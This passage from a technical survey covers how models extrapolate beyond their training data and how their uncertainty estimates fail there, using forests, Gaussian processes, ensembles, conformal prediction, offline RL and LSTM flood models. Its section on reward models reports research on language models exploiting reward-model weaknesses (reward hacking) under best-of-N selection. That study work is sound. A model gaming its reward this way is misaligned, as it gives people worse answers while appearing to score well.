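Confidence on ordinary test images also fell by 19 to 28 percentage points. A larger prior variance lowers confidence everywhere, so the researchers chose the variance to balance high confidence on familiar images against low confidence on random noise. The test used the same kind of unfamiliar input as this tuning, which favours the method.

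The theorem covers only two classes, and experiments with more classes gave mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, a Bayesian last layer reduced average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 5.9% for CIFAR-100, but confidence for MNIST stayed at 99.9%. An approximation over all layers, which takes more compute, reduced it to 55.6% for MNIST, still far above the 10% expected from guessing evenly among ten digits.

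Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining confidence to the finite number of units. The variance of the score grows with the square of distance when there are finitely many units, but with the cube when there are infinitely many and their kinks continue outwards without end. The five-point model with a unit at every whole number shows this faster growth. Its standard deviation rose from 11 to 29 when the distance beyond the data doubled from 4 to 8, and each further doubling multiplies it by about 2.8. The score itself only doubles each time, so the adjusted score shrinks towards 0 and every class ends up with the same probability.

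Their method adds such units to a trained network, in the form of a Gaussian process whose variance is close to zero near the origin, where they assume the centred data lie. The mean prediction stays the same everywhere, and the uncertainty barely changes near the data. In a regression model, the method would therefore widen the interval at x = 8 but leave the prediction at 44.

### Bayesian trees

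**BART** (Bayesian additive regression trees), which Chipman, George and McCulloch introduced in 2010, predicts with a sum of many small trees. Under the standard prior, the top of a tree splits with probability 95%, a cell one level down with probability 24%, and a cell two levels down with probability 11%. The constant that a tree predicts in each cell has a normal prior. The algorithm draws many sets of trees from the posterior, and the spread of their predictions, plus the noise, gives a prediction interval.

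Wang, He and Hahn (2022) write in *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* that BART should ideally predict roughly its prior far from the data. Like the tree ensembles described earlier, standard implementations place splits only within the range of the training inputs, so they do not do this. The training examples in an outermost cell narrow the distribution of the cell's constant, and that narrowed distribution applies at any distance from the data. This is why BART's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere in the simulations by Cho and colleagues.

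**Mondrian forests** also consist of random trees, but their splits apply only where there are data. *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2016) adapted them to regression. For each cell, the algorithm finds the smallest box around the cell's examples. It picks a feature at random, with probability proportional to the length of the box along that feature, and cuts the box at a random point. Neither choice depends on the outcomes. The tree does not specify any splits outside the box. Every cut also has a random time, and larger boxes tend to get their first cut sooner (Balog, 2015, *The Mondrian Process in Machine Learning*).

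A new input passes down the tree from the top. Whenever it lies outside a cell's box, there is some chance that a cut would have separated it from the cell's examples if it had been there during training. That chance is

1 − exp(−Δ · η)

where η is the input's distance outside the box, summed over the features, and Δ is the time between the previous cut and the cell's own. If a cut separates the input, it gets a new cell that contains no examples. The prediction for that cell comes from the distribution one level up, with extra variance. The tree's final prediction is a weighted average over all the levels at which this can happen.

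If the trees keep splitting until each of the five points is alone, adding x = 8 extends the box from 0–4 to 0–8. The first cut falls at a uniformly random point, so in half of the trees it lands between 4 and 8 and separates x = 8 from the training points. This happens in 20% of the trees at x = 5 and in 99.5% at x = 800. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set the prior mean and variance to those of the training outcomes (6 and 34.8 here), so the forest predicts about 6 ± 5.9 at x = 800, like the Gaussian process. At x = 8 its prediction still lies between 6 and the outcomes near the edge of the data.

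On a problem with two features, the spread between the trees of an ordinary random forest stayed low in regions without training data, while the Mondrian forest's variance rose smoothly with distance. Both models were also trained on records of 700,000 flights and tested on the delays of the next 100,000. The Mondrian forest's 90% intervals contained 90% of the delays, and the random forest's contained 83%. With five million training flights, both were overconfident, and their intervals contained 83% and 80% respectively. The pattern of delays had changed over time, which can't be detected from distance in the inputs.

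The Mondrian forest's better intervals came with a larger typical error, 26.6 against 24.1 for the random forest on the smaller data set. Because its splits are chosen without using the outcomes, many of them can fall on irrelevant features. Its mean prediction also stays within the range of the training outcomes, so if the outcomes continue as the squares of x, a Mondrian forest is as wrong at x = 8 as other trees that predict a constant in each cell.

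### Gaussian processes in the cells of a tree

Wang and colleagues' method, XBART-GP, keeps BART's trees but changes a tree's prediction when a new input lies outside the range of the examples in its cell. A Gaussian process trained on those examples then replaces the cell's constant. Its prior mean is that constant, and its prior variance is the variance of all the outcomes divided by the number of trees. Far from the examples, each tree's prediction returns to its constant, and the trees' variances add up to the variance of the outcomes. If BART predicted 16 at the edge of the five points, XBART-GP would predict about 16 ± 5.9 far beyond them. Its prediction would level off at the same value as BART's, but with a wider interval.

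One simulation used 200 training examples with ten features and drew test inputs with a 50% larger standard deviation, so that about half fell outside the training range. The table shows how often 90% intervals contained the outcome for those inputs. The middle column is for Jackknife+, which builds intervals from the model's error on each training example when it is trained without that example.

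| True function | BART | BART with Jackknife+ | XBART-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 58.4% | 62.6% | 81.6% |
| Rising with distance from a fixed point | 29.7% | 30.5% | 47.4% |
| Sine and products of features | 61.5% | 56.7% | 70.5% |
| Largest of three features | 77.4% | 79.8% | 87.3% |

Jackknife+ hardly helped, because errors inside the range of the training data contain no information about how the function continues outside it. XBART-GP improved coverage in every case, but on the function that rises with distance from a point, its intervals still missed more than half of the outcomes, because the function keeps rising in every direction while the predictions return to the value at the edge of the training data. According to the XBART-GP paper, there is no guarantee that any method of extrapolation will succeed.

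*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* applies a similar idea to a single tree that splits on weighted sums of features. The weights in each split have a posterior distribution, so an input can fall in different cells on different draws. The prediction blends the cell's mean outcome with a Gaussian process, which counts for more the farther the input is from the centre of the cell's examples. This distance accounts for how the features vary together.

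The new tree had a lower error than the same tree with constant cells on 14 of 20 public data sets, a higher error on five and the same error on one. This comparison is too favourable to the new tree, because the paper chose between two kernels by their error on the test data. It also tests extrapolation little, because random splits of a data set leave few test inputs beyond the training range. A separate experiment tested extrapolation with three features that were between 0 and 1 in training and between 1.3 and 2 in testing. The new tree's error was much lower there, and its uncertainty rose with distance from the training data. However, the true function was linear, and a function that levelled off at the edge of the training range would have favoured the constant cells.

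### Prior-fitted networks

A **prior-fitted network** gets its prior from its training examples. Its developers write a program that generates random data sets, hide some of the outcomes in each, and train a network to predict the hidden outcomes from the rest. An analyst then gives the trained network a real table in which some rows have known outcomes and others do not. The network returns a probability distribution for each unknown outcome in one pass, with no further training.

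This training teaches the network to imitate Bayesian prediction. Suppose 1,000 of the generated tables contain the five points, and the outcome at x = 8 is 64 in 700 of them and 16 in the other 300. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, and its average over these tables is smallest when the network gives 70% to 64 and 30% to 16. Those are the posterior probabilities when the prior is the distribution of tables the program generates. The network's prediction can have two separate peaks, unlike the normal distribution that a Gaussian process predicts.

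The best-known family of such networks is TabPFN, from Prior Labs. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the latest version, which learned only from synthetic tables, totaling more than eight trillion tokens, and accepts up to a million training rows. To make a table, the generator draws a random graph of cause and effect between variables. It fills the variables at the start of the graph with noise and computes the others by applying randomly chosen functions to their causes. Some variables then become features and one becomes the outcome. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real data sets, TabPFN-3 beat every other model in Prior Labs' comparison, including extensively tuned boosted trees, which suggests that the synthetic tables resemble many real ones.

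Beyond the data, the network's prediction depends on how the synthetic functions continue there and on whether its training included predictions in such regions. The earlier TabPFN-2.5 handled most wave-like data well but struggled with rapid oscillations. TabPFN-3 predicts them well, which Prior Labs attributes to better sine functions in the generator. The company also added training tasks whose hidden rows lie outside the distribution of the visible ones, and it shows an example in which the new model extrapolates. It notes that most tree-based algorithms and most similar networks cannot do this. The network's design changed in the same release, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the new synthetic tables. The section on testing before deployment reports measurements of how well TabPFN extrapolates.

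If no synthetic curve ever levelled off, even a network that imitated the prior perfectly would give almost no probability to 16 at x = 8. The remedy is to change the prior, as it is for a Gaussian process with an unsuitable kernel, but here that means generating new tables and training the network again.

A real table may also be unlike any the generator produces. The network takes the whole table as input, so such a table lies in a region of its input space without training data. A Gaussian process would still compute the exact posterior for its prior, even if that prior were unsuitable for the table. The network was trained to approximate a posterior only on the generated tables, so its output for a very different table is an extrapolation, like that of any other neural network. Its confidence is part of the same output, so it isn't an independent check on the prediction.

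## Why predictions stay confident without data, and how search finds the errors

Many models return a measure of confidence with each prediction, such as a probability, a standard deviation or an interval. This measure also comes from a function fitted to the training data, so its value at x = 8 depends on inductive bias too.

An outcome can be uncertain for two reasons. **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from randomness in the outcome itself. If readings at x = 4 scatter around 16 with a standard deviation of 1, taking more readings won't reduce the scatter. **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. The five points alone don't show whether the curve reaches 64 at x = 8 or stays at 16, but a single reading there would largely settle the question. Several common confidence figures measure only aleatoric uncertainty, so they can indicate high confidence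 where epistemic uncertainty is large.

### Probabilities, noise estimates and the spread between trees

The softmax probability of a class estimates how often that class occurs among similar inputs. If half of all very blurred animal photographs show cats, the correct probability of a cat in such a photograph is 50%, whether the network learned from ten of them or ten million. The probability does not depend on how much data supports it, and Hein and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks it approaches 100% far from the data. In an example from Valdenegro-Toro with images of ordinary size and brightness, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothes.

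A regression network trained with a Gaussian likelihood loss also predicts the variance of the noise. For one example, that loss is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where μ is the predicted mean and σ² the predicted variance. For a given mean, the loss is smallest when σ² equals the typical squared error at that input. A network that passes almost exactly through the five points therefore learns a variance close to zero at each of them. At x = 8 the variance output simply continues, and no example there penalises a value that is too small.

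*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured how such figures behave beyond the training data. It compared 12 methods for building 95% intervals on seven engineering data sets, with each method tuned only on the training data. The easiest test used a random share of the same data. In the hardest, five of the data sets had test inputs entirely outside the training range, such as concrete older or ships faster than any in the training data. In the other two, the inputs looked familiar but their relation to the output had changed (concept shift), because of a new type of engine fault in one and an air-quality sensor's first winter in the other.

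One of the methods, NGBoost, uses boosted trees to predict a mean and a noise variance. Its 95% intervals contained 88% of the outcomes in the easiest test and 40% in the hardest.

The spread between the trees of a random forest comes instead from resampling the training data. In the five-point example, it is 4.1 at every x from 4 upwards. A quantile regression forest forms its interval from the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the training outcomes in the cells where a new input falls. Beyond the data, the interval stays the same as at the edge. Lawal and colleagues trained one on the heating loads of buildings whose glazing area was at most 25%, and tested it on buildings with 40%. Its mean prediction was 22.8 kWh/m² at both levels, while the mean observed load at 40% was 25.4. Its intervals contained 2% of the outcomes. On data about yachts, whose resistance in the water rises steeply with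 speed, the intervals of every tree-based method contained none of the outcomes.

### Disagreement between separately trained networks

A **deep ensemble**, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, consists of several networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. The prediction is their average. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, write the variance of an ensemble of M networks as

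σ²(x) = (1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ(x))²

The first term is the average of the noise variances that the networks predict, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of their predicted means around the ensemble's mean μ(x), which estimates epistemic uncertainty. Classifier uncertainty can be separated in a similar way. If two networks both give a photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic because their predictions differ.

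As in Bayesian averaging, networks that agree on the training data can disagree elsewhere, but nothing forces them to. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that their disagreement comes only from randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble does not compare new inputs with the training inputs. Researchers must therefore test experimentally whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs.

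The ReLU networks in the five-point example show how a shared inductive bias can lead models to agree on a wrong answer. One network predicted 44 at x = 8 and another predicted 52, so an ensemble of the two predicts 48 with a standard deviation of 4. The value 64 is four standard deviations above that prediction, and 16 is eight below. Training on more squares of numbers between 0 and 4 would move both predictions towards 48 and shrink the disagreement towards zero, although the true value could still be 64 or 16.

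In practice, ensembles often do better than this example suggests. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that several independent benchmarks found ensembles better than approximate Bayesian methods at accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs, though the advantage narrows when the individual networks are well calibrated. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) trained models of turbulent flow on one part of the input space and tested them on the rest. Outside the training region, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were second best, after those of an exact Gaussian process, but they were too small at the border of the training data.

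The ensembles that Lawal and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. Their intervals were usually wider where their errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the data sets in the hardest test. Yet the intervals contained only 60% of the outcomes. An engineer could use them to rank predictions by risk, but not to estimate the size of the error.

Vieira and colleagues found a case where even the ranking of inputs by uncertainty fails. They used graph neural networks, in which each node combines information from its neighbours, to predict traffic speeds on a road network. They scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors (lower is better). A constant prediction with the mean and spread of the training data scored 1.37, a single network 2.51, an ensemble of five 2.39, and a Gaussian process on the road network 0.98. The ensemble's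 uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes highest at the roads with training data, while the Gaussian process's uncertainty grew with distance from those roads.

The traffic task was an extreme case, but the ensembles also gained little on the other data sets. In image recognition, ensembles typically give the correct answers about 20% more likelihood than a single network. On the graph data sets, the gain was below 1% for classification and usually about 5% for regression. Most of it came from slightly better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. Under covariate shift, where errors grew, the gain stayed below 3%.

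The networks had found different weights for nearly the same function. A network with the average of their weights generally performed worse than any one of them, which would not happen if their weights were the same. The proposed explanation is that combining information from neighbours makes predictions change little from one node to the next. Because all the networks match the outcomes at the training nodes, their predictions would then differ little at nearby nodes. Vieira and colleagues prove a bound on the disagreement that depends on this smoothness and on how well the other nodes connect to the training nodes.

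### Conformal intervals

**Conformal prediction** turns any model's predictions into intervals, using the model's errors on data not used to train it. In the simplest version, the analyst trains the model on one part of the data and calculates its absolute errors on the rest, the calibration cases. For a 90% interval with 99 calibration cases, the analyst takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.5, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.5.

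The method works because the error on a new case is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This requires the cases to be **exchangeable**, meaning that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. For a desired miss rate α, the guarantee is then

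P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where C(X) is the interval for the new input X and Y is its outcome. It holds for any model and any distribution, even with few cases. With only five calibration cases, for example, the rule for a 90% interval asks for the sixth smallest error, which does not exist, so the interval is infinite.

The coverage probability is an average over inputs. A method with 90% coverage could include every outcome for the most common 90% of inputs and none for the rarest 10%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman with proving that, if inputs are continuous, no method can guarantee coverage at every input for all distributions unless some of its intervals are infinitely long.

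At x = 8 the average guarantee does not apply either, because an input there is not exchangeable with calibration inputs between 0 and 4. The procedure still returns an interval, which is 15.5 to 16.5 for a tree and 43.5 to 44.5 for the ReLU network. The width of both intervals comes from errors measured where the model had data.

Exchangeability can also fail when conditions do not change. One of the data sets Lawal and colleagues used contains thousands of sensor records from jet engines, many from each engine. When they drew the calibration cases at random from all records, the model had already learned from other records of the same engines, so its calibration errors were too small. Compared with setting aside whole engines for calibration, this made the intervals 10 to 30% narrower and lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points.

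### Reweighting, and where it stops

Under covariate shift within the training support, Shimodaira's weighting can also correct the calibration errors. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each error by the ratio of densities w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x), so that calibration cases resembling the new inputs count for more. The new case's own error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite and gives it the share

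w(x) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x))

of the total weight. The width of the interval is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. If the new case's share is larger than α, the finite errors never reach that level, and the interval is infinite. With 99 calibration cases of weight 1 and a 90% interval, this happens when w(x) exceeds 11.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings, using linear regression. They sampled test cases to favor certain inputs by a known amount. Ordinary 90% intervals contained 82.2% of the outcomes on average, and reweighted intervals contained 90.8%. Coverage varied more between trials for the reweighted intervals because a few heavily weighted cases determined their width.

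The theorem assumes that any inputs possible in use are also possible in training. At x = 8 the training density is zero, so the ratio is undefined. As the training density falls towards zero, the ratio grows without limit, the new case's share approaches 1, and the interval becomes infinite. An infinite interval is reasonable because the calibration errors contain no information about errors at x = 8.

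In practice, analysts must estimate the ratio, often with a classifier trained to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p) when both groups are equally large. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that this estimate is unstable where training data are scarce, because p is close to 1 there and small errors in p change the ratio greatly. If x = 8 gets a p of 0.99, the ratio is 99 and the interval in the example above is infinite. A less certain classifier that gives 0.9 produces a ratio of 9 and an unjustified finite interval.

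Lawal and colleagues found that the reweighted method returned infinite intervals for 98% of test cases on the five data sets with inputs beyond the training range. On the concrete data, it gave finite intervals for 3% of test cases, and these contained only 67% of the outcomes. The method also returned infinite intervals for many inputs within the support if few calibration cases resembled them. In the intermediate test, where training and test inputs overlapped, this happened for 26% of cases on average over six data sets. Using the exact ratios, which the researchers knew from how they had split the data, raised the figure to 28%, so errors in the estimated ratio were not the cause.

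*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) addresses inputs with only a little training data, where large ratios make coverage too low. The method caps the ratio while estimating it, then aims for slightly higher coverage to make up for the cap. It does not extend to inputs outside the support. If 30% of future inputs lie there, even perfect coverage of the rest guarantees only 70% coverage overall.

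The table compares the main types of interval in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the 95% intervals, averaged over all seven data sets. Width is expressed as a share of the range of outcomes.

| Source of the interval | Coverage, random test cases | Coverage, hardest test | Width, hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted noise variance (NGBoost) | 88% | 40% | 0.15 |
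| Quantiles in the cells of a forest | 93% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Conformal, reweighted | 96% | 88% of the cases with a finite interval | 0.36 |

The reweighted method gave a finite interval for only 15% of cases in the hardest test, so its 88% coverage is not comparable with the other figures. Of the other methods, the two that use a Gaussian process had the highest coverage because their intervals widen with distance from the training data. On one data set, a Gaussian process covered every outcome, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes.

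Methods with low prediction error could still have low coverage. The three methods with the smallest errors in the hardest test all relied on trees, and their intervals contained only 40 to 55% of the outcomes. Every method's errors grew outside the training data, but the intervals of these three did not widen.

### Intervals that widen with distance

*Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data* (Chen and Ferson, 2026) proposes a conformal method that accounts for an input's distance from the centre of the training data. For each calibration case, the method calculates this distance and the discrepancy between the outcome and the predicted distribution. It then fits two polynomials of distance that enclose the discrepancies as tightly as possible, one from below and one from above. For a new input within the largest training distance, it takes the midpoint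 between the two polynomials as the discrepancy. For an input farther out, it takes the upper polynomial. The method then widens the prediction to include every distribution within that discrepancy. The result is a **probability box**, a pair of limits between which the true cumulative distribution should lie.

Chen and Ferson tested this on y = x³ with noise of standard deviation 3. They trained on 40 points between −4 and 4 and predicted from −8 to 8. The true value rises from 64 at x = 4 to 512 at x = 8, while a straight line continuing the slope at x = 4 would reach only 256. A network that predicted a mean and a noise variance did badly with so few points. The band from a mixture of networks drawn from an approximate posterior enclosed the observations within the training range but not beyond it. The new method's band enclosed them throughout, even far outside that range.

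Chen and Ferson also tested eight public data sets, holding out the inputs furthest from the centre. The new method covered every outcome in all eight, compared with 89 to 100% for the mixture and 15 to 86% for the network with a noise variance. However, its bands can be very wide. For distant inputs, the average gap between the two limits, divided by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcomes, was 1.2 on the yacht data, 13 on concrete, 75 on a power plant and 242 on ship engines. A band 242 times as wide as the usual range of outcomes is of no use for a decision. The upper polynomial is also an extrapolation, since it is based on discrepancies at distances within the data. It worked for the cubic function, but errors that grew faster than the polynomial would fall outside the band.

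### What selection does to errors

In many applications, a program searches for the input with the highest prediction, such as the molecule predicted to be most active or the move predicted to be best. Errors matter more here than when the inputs are given, because the search favours inputs whose predictions are too high.

Suppose there are 100 options, each with a true value of 0, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction has a 0.6% chance of exceeding 2.5, so there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 100 does. On average, the option with the highest prediction has a predicted value of about 2.5, although its true value is 0. Searching more options finds larger errors, even with the same model. The highest prediction averages about 1.5 with ten options and almost 3.9 with 10,000.

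Choosing the option with the highest prediction also favours options without data, because their prediction errors are larger. Suppose 90 options resemble the training data and have a true value of 1, and their prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are unfamiliar and have a true value of 0, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. One of the ten unfamiliar options will then have the highest prediction about 95% of the time. In the five-point example, a search for the x between 0 and 10 with the highest ReLU network prediction would choose x = 10, the input furthest from the data, where the network predicts 58.

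A common remedy is **pessimism**, which ranks options by the prediction minus a multiple of its uncertainty. Subtracting two standard deviations from every prediction in the example reduces the chance of choosing an unfamiliar option from 95% to about 6%. But this requires the estimated uncertainty to be larger for unfamiliar options. The spread between a forest's trees is constant beyond x = 4, so subtracting it would lower all the forest's predictions there equally and leave their order unchanged.

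### Offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. Many algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s. They repeatedly move it towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In **offline reinforcement learning**, the program learns from a fixed record of past actions, such as the treatments that doctors chose, and cannot try anything new.

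The maximum in this formula picks the highest estimated value among all actions, including actions that never occur in the record in that state, whose values are extrapolations. It therefore tends to pick a value that is too high. This overestimate then enters the value of the previous state, where another maximum adds to it. If every action is worth 0 and each state offers 100 actions with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the overestimate is about 2.5 one step back and about 5 two steps back. With γ = 0.99 it would approach 250 in a long chain. A program that could act would try the overestimated action, get a reward of 0 and correct its estimate, but a program that learns only from a fixed record can't do this.

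Fujimoto, Meger and Precup described this problem in 2019 and called it extrapolation error. They showed that a standard algorithm could learn much worse behaviour than the program that collected the data, even when both trained on the same record. They addressed this by allowing only actions similar to those in the record. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes two later approaches. Conservative Q-learning (2020) lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, and implicit Q-learning (2021) changes the update to avoid evaluating them.

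### Reward models and the best of many responses

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human preferences. A **reward model** is a network that scores a response to a prompt. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers usually assume that people prefer a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so people prefer a response that leads by 2 points about 88% of the time. Training chooses the scores that make the recorded preferences most likely. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to all of them changes no probability.

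In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. The rejected answer was "Jacob Zuma", and the preferred one named Cyril Ramaphosa in two polite sentences that also advised checking recent sources. The preferred answer was correct, but longer and more cautious. If the correct answers in the training pairs are mostly the longer ones, the data do not determine how the scoring model should score a long wrong answer. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model trained to maximise the score may exploit such weaknesses. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model.

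Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested this method with a small language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose to 79.3% as N increased and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

Their remedy is a form of pessimism. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. This network makes larger errors on unusual kinds of response than on familiar ones, so the program subtracts a multiple of that error from the score before choosing a response. The table shows accuracy at N = 512 on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

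| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped in every test, although the second network was trained only on GSM8K responses. On the two harder tests, the program did best when it chose the most familiar-looking response without using the reward model. Yu and colleagues think the reward model's scores there reflected superficial features such as length. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong response first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. That response also didn't follow the required answer format, so some of the gain may come from selecting correctly formatted answers.

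Accuracy also depended on the choice of uncertainty measure. When the second network learned to reproduce a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9%. Larger versions of the second network reproduced the features better but led to slightly lower accuracy, because they also reproduced the features of unusual responses well.

Sahoo and colleagues report a case where uncertainty rose as distance from the training data fell. They first trained a language model on preference pairs at three settings, with more conservative settings keeping it closer to the original model. They then trained each version further to raise its average score from three reward models. The more conservative the first stage, the closer the responses were to the reward models' training data, with a distance of 0.175 at the least conservative setting and 0.163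 at the most. Yet disagreement between the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09, and the paper's measure of how far the scores outpaced true accuracy rose from 31 to 146.

The paper concludes that conservative training pushed the responses out of the reward models' training distribution, but the distances it measured changed in the opposite direction. The study is also small, with three settings and one combination of models. The scores lagged behind true accuracy for most of training, and the measure of damage counts only the periods when they were ahead.

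Part of the conflict may come from how distance was defined. Sahoo and colleagues measured how far each response was from the average of the training examples, not from the nearest one. If data lie on a circle, their average is the centre, where there are no data. A response can therefore move closer to the average while moving further from the nearest example that the reward models learned from.

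## Record floods and record weather

Forecasters need their models most when a river or a temperature is about to break a record. Neural networks now compete with physics-based models in flood and weather forecasting, so researchers can compare how the two behave during record events.

### Why an LSTM has a highest possible flood

Many hydrologists predict river flow with **long short-term memory** (LSTM) networks, which process the weather day by day. Each unit keeps a memory value c, the cell state, and produces an output h. Its inputs x are the day's rain and temperature and fixed attributes of the catchment, the area that drains into the river. From x and the previous day's outputs h′, the unit computes four numbers, each with its own weights W, U and b:

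- the input gate i, the forget gate f and the output gate o, each equal to σ(Wx + Uh′ + b)
- a candidate value g = tanh(Wx + Uh′ + b)

It then updates its memory and its output, where c′ is yesterday's memory:

c = f · c′ + i · g

h = o · tanh(c)

The sigmoid function σ keeps each gate's value between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate sets how much of the new value enters, and the output gate sets how much of the memory reaches the output.

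The predicted flow is a constant plus a weighted sum of the outputs h. Every h lies between −1 and 1, so the prediction cannot exceed the constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, with a constant of 1 and weights of 5 and −3, the prediction stays below 9 however much rain falls.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated this ceiling for five networks of 64 units that they had trained on ten years of daily data from Swiss catchments. They measured flow as a depth of water over the whole catchment, so it can be compared with rainfall. The networks predicted ordinary flow well in later years, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84, against 0.50 for a conventional model. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than the mean flow.

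The average ceiling was 73 mm a day. The largest flow in the training data was 183 mm, during a flood in August 2005, so the networks could not reproduce the worst floods they had trained on. Only 66 days in the data, about 0.01% of the total, had flows above 73 mm. Fitting those days better would barely have reduced the training error and might have made predictions for ordinary days worse. Baste and colleagues also mention noisy measurements as a possible cause, but their experiments could not separate the explanations.

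### Storms beyond the record

Baste and colleagues used design storms to test how the networks respond to extreme rain. Engineers plan infrastructure with these storms, which are statistical estimates of the rainfall a place should expect once in, say, 300 years. The researchers picked 201 very wet days in 25 catchments and replaced the recorded rain with one-, three- and five-day storms of increasing rarity.

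The networks' highest predicted flow was 60 mm a day, from a one-day storm of 304 mm. The largest daily rainfall in training was 234 mm. Even five days of 1,000 mm each, together more than Switzerland's highest recorded total for a whole year, did not raise the prediction above 60 mm a day.

In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the predicted flow rose by only 6%, so the predicted share of rain that ran off fell by about a quarter. Hydrologists expect this share to rise, or at least not to fall, because soaked ground absorbs less.

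Saturation of the cell states explains only part of this. Baste and colleagues counted a unit as saturated when tanh(c) was at least 0.9 or at most −0.9. In the one-day storms, roughly 40 to 75% of the units were saturated, and heavier rain hardly changed the number. One reason is that i and g are both smaller than 1 in size, so a single day adds less than 1 to a cell state, and tanh(1) is only 0.76. A unit whose cell state starts at zero therefore needs at least two days of rain to saturate, and three-day storms did saturate many more units. In most one-day storms, the input gate blocked the signal from the extreme rain or the forget gate discarded most of the earlier memory, whereas a real catchment cannot make rain disappear.

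The table compares these networks with larger ones and with a hybrid model. All values are in millimetres a day.

| Model | Ceiling | Highest flow predicted in the storm tests | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 units, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 units, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 units, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |
| Hybrid model | none | 144 | 183 |

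More units and more data helped, but the predictions stayed far below the largest floods in training and still flattened as the rain increased. Giving extra weight to the largest error in the loss function raised the ceiling to about 101 mm, but the predicted floods did not rise as much, and the overall score fell from 0.84 to 0.75. A newer variant, which uses an exponential function instead of a sigmoid in its input and forget gates, had a lower ceiling of about 66 mm.

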